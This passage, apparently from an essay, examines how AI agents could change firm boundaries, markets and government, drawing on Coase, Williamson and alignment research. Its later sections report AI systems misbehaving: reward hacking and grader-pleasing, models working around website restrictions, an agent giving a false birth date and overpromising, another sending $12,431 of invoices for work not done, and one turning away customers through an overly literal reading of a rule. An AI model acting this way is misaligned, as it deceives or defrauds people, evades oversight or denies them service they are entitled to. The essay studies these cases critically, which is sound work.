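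*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2000) examined whether drivers own their trucks. A driver who owns a truck has a reason to treat it well, which is the incentive that Grossman and Hart's theory attributes to ownership. A computer that records how the truck is driven gives a company another way to get careful driving. After these computers were adopted, fewer drivers owned their trucks, especially on long hauls and hauls with specialised trailers, and drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with the computers. Baker and Hubbard concluded that such technology may lead to less independent contracting and larger firms.

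AI agents could do both jobs at once, in far more occupations than trucking. A company will probably outsource more work if it uses them mainly to find and schedule outside suppliers. If it uses them mainly to check its own employees' work, it may bring more work in-house because it has less need to rely on independent contractors' self-interest.

### The "Coasean singularity"

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect this to shift what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not say in which direction. Most of their discussion concerns consumers, though business purchasing is one of their examples.

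The savings they describe are largest before a contract is signed. An AI agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, read every review, and bargain for longer than a person would, because it uses computing power instead of a person's time. In their example, an AI agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. People who trade rarely would gain most, such as a family that buys a house once a decade from professional sellers.

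An AI agent needs an accurate description of what its user wants, which is easier to give for some transactions than for others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may care about schools, commuting time, the age of the building and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing them can add up. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect adoption to depend heavily on how complicated people's preferences are. The same should hold for companies, which can delegate an order for standard bolts more easily than an order for a component that nobody has made before.

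This limits how far AI agents are likely to move the boundary of the firm. Companies already buy standard goods such as bolts on the market. According to Williamson, they keep specialised work in-house because they fear a hold-up after the contract is signed. AI agents cannot remove that danger by finding more bidders beforehand, but they could reduce it by drafting contracts that cover more contingencies and by monitoring more closely for breaches. However, a court would still have to be able to verify a breach, and easier bargaining also makes it easier for an opportunistic partner to keep reopening the terms.

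AI agents may have a larger effect on hiring, because they make better ways of matching people to jobs practical. One such method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a version for jobs, each worker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. An employer can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives. The matches become final when nobody has any applications left to make. At that point, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to what they have.

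The procedure needs people to rank long lists of options, which they find tedious, so most matching sites recommend the same popular options to everyone. An AI agent could write the ranking from a description in ordinary language. It could also ask awkward questions. For example, a job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what the question will suggest to the employer. If both sides commit their AI agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, asking this one reveals nothing about the applicant.

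Better matching would favour the market by helping a firm that wants a specialist for two weeks, but it would also help a firm that wants to recruit permanent staff. Some early evidence suggests that AI works well for matching. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job seekers did better when an AI system interviewed them than when a person did. This result bears on both sides of Coase's comparison, since an interview is a cost of using the labour market that a firm incurs to bring someone inside.

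### New costs in place of old ones

Some of the savings from AI agents will raise costs for others. When AI can write a tailored application in seconds, each job seeker has reason to send many more, and employers have to read them all or find a way to avoid it. Employers may also choose worse, because a careful letter no longer shows real interest. Charging applicants a small fee would restore some of that signal. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for access.

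Sellers will also respond to their customers' use of AI agents, possibly by putting more effort into making their products and prices harder to compare. They did this when the internet made comparison easier, which is partly why price differences between shops persisted, although many economists had expected them to disappear. AI agents might even widen price differences by finding the product that suits each customer best, since a customer who strongly prefers one product is less likely to switch to another because of its price.

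Businesses also need to know who they are dealing with, since one person can run a thousand AI agents that pass for a thousand customers. A website can require users to log in, but a user can then start an AI agent, and open another account if the site bans the first. Some companies propose to verify that each account belongs to a different person, for instance by scanning the iris, but this works well only if a great many people agree to be scanned. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the gains will exceed all these costs.

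### Who supplies the AI agent?

The question of whose AI agent a customer uses raises the same issue as the old dispute over airline listings. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish AI agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" AI agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shopper's own AI agent can compare Amazon with Walmart and remember the shopper's tastes at both. Amazon's agent would know Amazon's products better and need no setup, but it might steer the shopper towards whatever earns Amazon the most. Platforms can also slow down or block outside AI agents. Andrey Fradkin, one of the chapter's authors, works for Amazon, although the chapter presents only its authors' views.

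In a published reply, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild argued that neither independent AI agents nor businesses' own chatbots will last in their present form. Today's independent agents mostly use websites as a person would, by clicking and filling in forms. This is unreliable, and many businesses are trying to stop it. The chatbots on businesses' sites are more stable, but they serve the business. Rothschild expects consumers' own AI agents to deal directly with businesses' AI agents, through connections built for the purpose.

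Whether AI agents shift work from firms to markets depends on whether platforms let their agents talk to anyone else's. Agents that can talk to each other in ordinary language could make communication between businesses cost almost nothing, but a platform can keep it expensive by blocking outside agents. Rothschild thinks platforms that manage this will lock in their customers and take most of the gains. Transaction costs would then depend partly on companies that profit from keeping them high, so better AI would not necessarily lower them. Customers may still accept a closed platform because it screens out fraud, and an open market would need some other way to do that.

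Rothschild also disagreed about where the largest changes will come. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to appear first in important transactions that already involve brokers, such as buying a house. Rothschild accepted this for as long as AI agents help with existing ways of working, but suggested that once businesses redesign their work around the agents, the gains may come from huge numbers of tiny purchases, some for less than a cent, that no person would find worth the trouble. Such purchases would enlarge the market without taking work away from firms, because nobody does that work now.

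Rothschild argued that researchers should compare the quality of AI agents' work with that of the people they would replace, who also misjudge what a customer wants. The standard should be higher when an AI agent can commit its user's money than when it only lists options.

### From the firm to the state

Samuel Hammond, now chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, applied Coase's reasoning to government in the foundation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He argued that states, like firms, take on work that people would find too expensive to arrange by contract. A city's residents could in theory own the air and negotiate with every polluter, but it is cheaper for a government to tax pollution.

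Monitoring is one of the costs that limit a government's size. Hammond cited research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. AI could make monitoring much cheaper, so one might expect governments to grow again.

Hammond expected liberal governments to lose ground instead, partly because the law restricts what they may monitor. Even if AI produced an almost perfect lie detector, the American constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves. Most private organisations are not bound by that rule. American law forbids employers to require lie-detector tests, but Hammond thought this ban would be unenforceable once a hidden recording of someone's face was enough to detect a lie. Private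 companies also adopt technology faster than governments. Hammond therefore expected people to get more of their security, schooling and dispute resolution from private providers.

His small-scale example is ride-hailing. Cities used to license taxis to protect passengers from bad drivers and unfair fares. Uber and Lyft connected riders and drivers directly and used ratings and tracking to enforce quality. Hammond writes in *AI and Leviathan* that taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. He overstated the change in control, because New York's taxi commission also licenses the drivers and cars that work for the apps. In trucking, by contrast, cheap monitoring led companies to own more of the trucks, while Uber used it to manage drivers who bring their own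 cars.

The essays include a timeline, which Hammond offered as informed speculation about what happens if the American government barely adapts. In it, most content on the internet is synthetic by 2027. Between 2032 and 2035, three people can build a company worth billions, AI-run firms contract with each other so fast that the boundaries between them blur, and overloaded courts push disputes towards AI arbitrators. After 2040, many cities turn themselves into company towns. The predictions about firms and governments cannot be checked until the 2030s. The earlier ones are mostly about what AI can do, so Hammond could be right about them and still be wrong about institutions.

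Hammond returned to the argument in February 2026 on *ForeCast*, a podcast by the research group Forethought. He discussed how falling transaction costs could privatise the nation-state and how a flood of AI-generated claims could overwhelm courts and regulators. He also warned that if governments enforced existing laws perfectly, the result would be effectively totalitarian.

The private bodies in Hammond's scenario are mostly hierarchies rather than markets in Coase's sense. A resident of a gated city that runs its own police and schools obeys its rules much as an employee follows a manager's orders. Residents buy homes, build careers and put their children in local schools, and much of that loses its value if they move, which weakens Hammond's answer that people who dislike the rules can leave. A company town could hold residents up by raising its fees once they had settled.

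## Could a firm staffed by AI grow beyond the old limits?

Coase thought that firms stop growing partly because managers can oversee only so much. Williamson pointed out that a merged company could apparently avoid this limit through what he called selective intervention, in which the parent lets its new division run as before and interferes only when doing so brings a net gain. The merged company would then never do worse than the two separate ones, and would sometimes do better. If this were true of every merger, a single firm would end up running everything. Williamson (2009) noted in *The limits of firms* that economies of scale do not explain why this doesn't happen, because a supplier that serves many customers could go on serving them after a merger.

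### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Williamson's explanation, selective intervention rests on promises that nobody can enforce. The parent promises that the division will keep its own profits, so that its managers still have a reason to economise. The managers promise to take care of equipment that now belongs to the parent. The parent also promises to interfere only when that brings a net gain, and to share the gain honestly. But the parent controls the accounts, so it can charge the division more for overheads or cut the price at which the division sells to the rest of the firm. Careless maintenance is slow to show and hard to prove. Courts will hear disputes over price or quality between two companies, but not between two divisions of the same company.

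Suppose the owner-manager of a parts maker could save $1m a year by reorganising her factory, but would find the effort worthwhile only if she gained more than $600,000. While she owns the business, she keeps the whole saving, so she reorganises. If she sells the business but stays on as manager, the new parent may promise to let her keep the saving. If she expects it to take half through the accounts, she would gain only $500,000, so she leaves the factory as it is. *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) explains that managers who doubt such promises will protect themselves at the firm's expense, even if the parent intends to keep its promise. Williamson expected merged firms to use weaker incentives, which give managers less to fight over but also less reason to economise.

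Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objected that the argument assumes courts work well for deals between companies. Where they do not, a firm may keep its promises better than a trading partner would. *More on Selective Intervention*, a post by Foss, describes a later survey that he and three colleagues made of 528 units of a European financial company. They found that units carried out head office's strategy better where staff saw head office intervene often. Interference therefore does not always demoralise staff. But Williamson expected the search for new ways to cut costs to suffer, which is different from following a strategy well.

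These promises matter because the division's managers have their own interests. If the managers were AI systems that wanted only what the firm wanted, they would work just as hard even if head office took all the savings.

### A company of copies

In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a firm staffed by AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He wrote that its AI workers would not have what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims. His example is Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies learned and pass it on to the other copies with almost no misunderstanding. Google might spend $100bn a year on computing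 power for the central version alone, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

Copying would also let a successful company reproduce itself. Gwern observed in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that markets select among companies, yet the best ones don't take over every industry. Gwern attributed this to companies being made of people. They cannot clone themselves as bacteria do, and a new division may have none of its parent's strengths. Patel expected AI firms to overcome this limit. A company that could copy a worker for any task would have little reason to pay another firm's markup, so he thought firms would probably become much larger. He was only 25% sure that his essay roughly described how such firms will work.

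Patel based this conclusion on Coase but considered mainly the cost of organising work inside the firm. AI also lowers the cost of using the market, which tends to make firms smaller. Two companies running copies of the same model might communicate almost as smoothly as two departments, if they trusted each other.

Patel did not think one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy. He drew on Gwern's argument that planning inside a firm needs an outside check. An owner whose only feedback was whether the business went bankrupt would learn one fact after billions of decisions, and could not tell which decisions caused the outcome. This feedback is slow and expensive, but it does not depend on the firm's own measurements. Internal planning is much faster, but a firm that relies on it can pursue the wrong target for years. A firm that had absorbed all its competitors would have little outside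 evidence that its plans were bad.

He also expected the principal-agent problem at the top of the firm to get worse. An AI chief executive would know everything that happened in the company, but shareholders would know about as little as they do now, so they would struggle to tell whether the AI was serving them. If it was not, every copy below it would faithfully carry out the wrong plan.

Patel's timeline has since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics had persuaded him that AI would soon automate AI research, where results are also easy to test, and that this would speed up everything else.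 In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who helped develop the 2025 essay, still has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's new forecast makes the question more urgent, but it adds little evidence about the size of firms. A business strategy is much harder to check than a proof, because profits can take years to arrive and have many causes.

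### How much can headquarters handle?

Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership gives a more precise way to ask when a central AI should run many businesses. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses it to re-examine the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of people on the spot. A café manager, for instance, knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat. In the paper's model, if she cannot pass that knowledge on to headquarters, she should own the ovens too, because they are worth nothing to headquarters without her and owning them gives her more reason to keep learning.

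AI can change this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Central ownership then has an advantage, because headquarters can make the cafés' decisions fit together, but only for as many cafés as it can keep track of. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that there are N units, of which headquarters can process K. Coordination multiplies the value of a little extra effort by λ (lambda). Local autonomy, a, is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Central ownership strengthens incentives in the K units that headquarters can coordinate, while local ownership gives all N managers something to fall back on if they part ways with headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

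λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If a firm has ten units and a local autonomy of 0.2, and headquarters can process only two of the units, coordination must make effort about 6.2 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. The threshold falls to about 2.5 if headquarters can process five units, and to 1.24 if it can process all ten. A modest gain from coordination would therefore be enough to favor central ownership if an AI headquarters could process every unit.

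Part of this fall comes from the formula's harsh assumption that units headquarters owns but cannot process are worth nothing. If those units kept their ordinary, uncoordinated value, the threshold for two units would be about 2.2 instead of 6.2, and the threshold for ten would still be 1.24. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be the better arrangement below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers', so the formula does not locate the point at which firms would switch.

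The threshold is never below 1, and coordinating unrelated businesses adds nothing. The model therefore gives a reason for a chain to own more of its cafés, or for a manufacturer to buy a closely linked supplier, but no reason for one firm to own everything.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local:

- Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a customer's expression means, and AI does worse in rare situations for which there is little data.
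- Distance causes delay. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to decide some things for itself, and a trading system may need to respond within milliseconds.
- Even contracts between machines would have gaps, so local AI agents might need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens.
- Competition law may block mergers, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot.

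They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may not be steady. Their evidence that centralisation has begun comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

### A reward function is an incomplete contract

Human managers in this model still need a reason to put in effort. Patel's AI workers would not, and Samuel Hammond has also claimed that AIs do not shirk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give reasons to doubt that this would make them reliable employees. Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. They cannot foresee every situation or measure everything they care about, so the rule does not score every action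 as people would. Contracts have gaps for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

On this view, AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, is a principal-agent problem. A boat that circles for points is in conflict with its designers because its reward differs from what they wanted, not because it has a selfish motive of the usual kind.

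Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the gaps with a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. Its reward function does not cover vases because there were none in the room during training, so when one later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. If she ignored them, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. The robot cannot take law and custom into account unless somebody builds in a way to consult them. A simple rule against breaking things would not be enough, since knocking over the vase might be justified if the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

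Today's language models have learned much about law and custom from text, and most would probably recognise that the vase matters. But the human worker is careful partly because a mistake could damage her savings or career. A model has neither, so a company that uses one has to rely on training and supervision instead.

Better training can cause trouble when only some of the work is measurable. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measurable tasks can draw effort away from other tasks. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. A car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for cooperating with other drivers, so developers may have to reward speed less than they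 could. The result also suggests an advantage of the weak incentives that Williamson expected inside large firms, because an employee on a salary has less reason to neglect work the firm cannot measure.

Recent experiments suggest that current models have this problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted. In a company, such a model would aim for a good performance review instead of serving its customers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended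 actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Neither finding shows that AI systems have their own interests and pursue them with guile, as Williamson's opportunists do. But a worker with the wrong goal harms a firm no matter why it has that goal, so a firm cannot assume that replacing people with AI will end its principal-agent problems.

### AI systems in charge of real businesses

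Several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses. In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Each business had $1,000 and a bank account and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first because it spent little. Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and many businesses started by people would also have lost money.

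The models' behavior is more informative than their earnings. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have, ignoring a term that most people would take for granted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. GPT-6.2 Astra read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it missed the rule's purpose and turned away paying customers.

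Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a more serious case. The startup gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs had to void them. The instruction left out fraud, just as the robot's reward function left out vases. Owners who tell an AI agent to maximise profit also want to avoid legal trouble, which a human manager would understand without being told.

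The trials also cast doubt on the idea that an AI manager can keep track of everything. A Gemini-based manager of a Stockholm café ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, an employee of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When earlier orders fell outside that limit, the model ordered again. At Andon's shop in San Francisco, an AI manager forgot the staff policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The AI manager recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time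 At San Francisco Store*).

AI managers can do far better in simulations. Researchers at Princeton University gave models a simulated startup with $1m and 500 days to run it, and Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47m, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). Most of the other models lost money. The simulation hid customers' preferences, so the models had to infer them from sales and complaints. But simulated customers cannot sue the company or call the police, and a simulation's designers decide in advance what can happen.

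### Attention, trust and shared mistakes

Memory failures are probably temporary, because each generation of models can consider more text at once and models can look up stored records. If models continue to improve, AI will relax the limit on managers' attention that Coase described. AI will also make expansion cheaper, since a company that has trained one good AI worker can copy it instead of recruiting and training another.

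More attention could make Williamson's problem worse, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a boss benefits from staying uninformed. Subordinates learn more about their work when they know that the boss lacks the information to overrule them. They could not have that assurance under an AI headquarters that read every message. The owner could instruct it to leave a division alone, but could change the instruction later.

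None of this would matter in a firm without human subordinates, but a firm that grows by buying others still has to deal with people. Founders who sell their companies for a share of future profits need to trust the buyer's accounts. So do inventors who license a patent in return for royalties, although they can go to court. Founders and inventors who expect to be cheated will invest less beforehand or refuse the deal, however well the buyer's AI managers work together.

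Copying makes a firm more vulnerable to shared mistakes than a large human organisation is. A thousand copies of one AI manager may all misjudge a new situation at once, whereas a thousand human managers will misjudge it in different ways and some of them may get it right. The copies are also poor at checking each other because they share the same blind spots. Gwern's account of evolution requires variation as well as copying, and a firm of identical workers has little variation. The firm could use several different models to check one another, but it would then lose some of the effortless communication that Patel expected would let it grow so large. Independent companies that use different models provide variety without anyone planning it, so a firm has a reason to keep buying from some of them even when its own copies would be cheaper.
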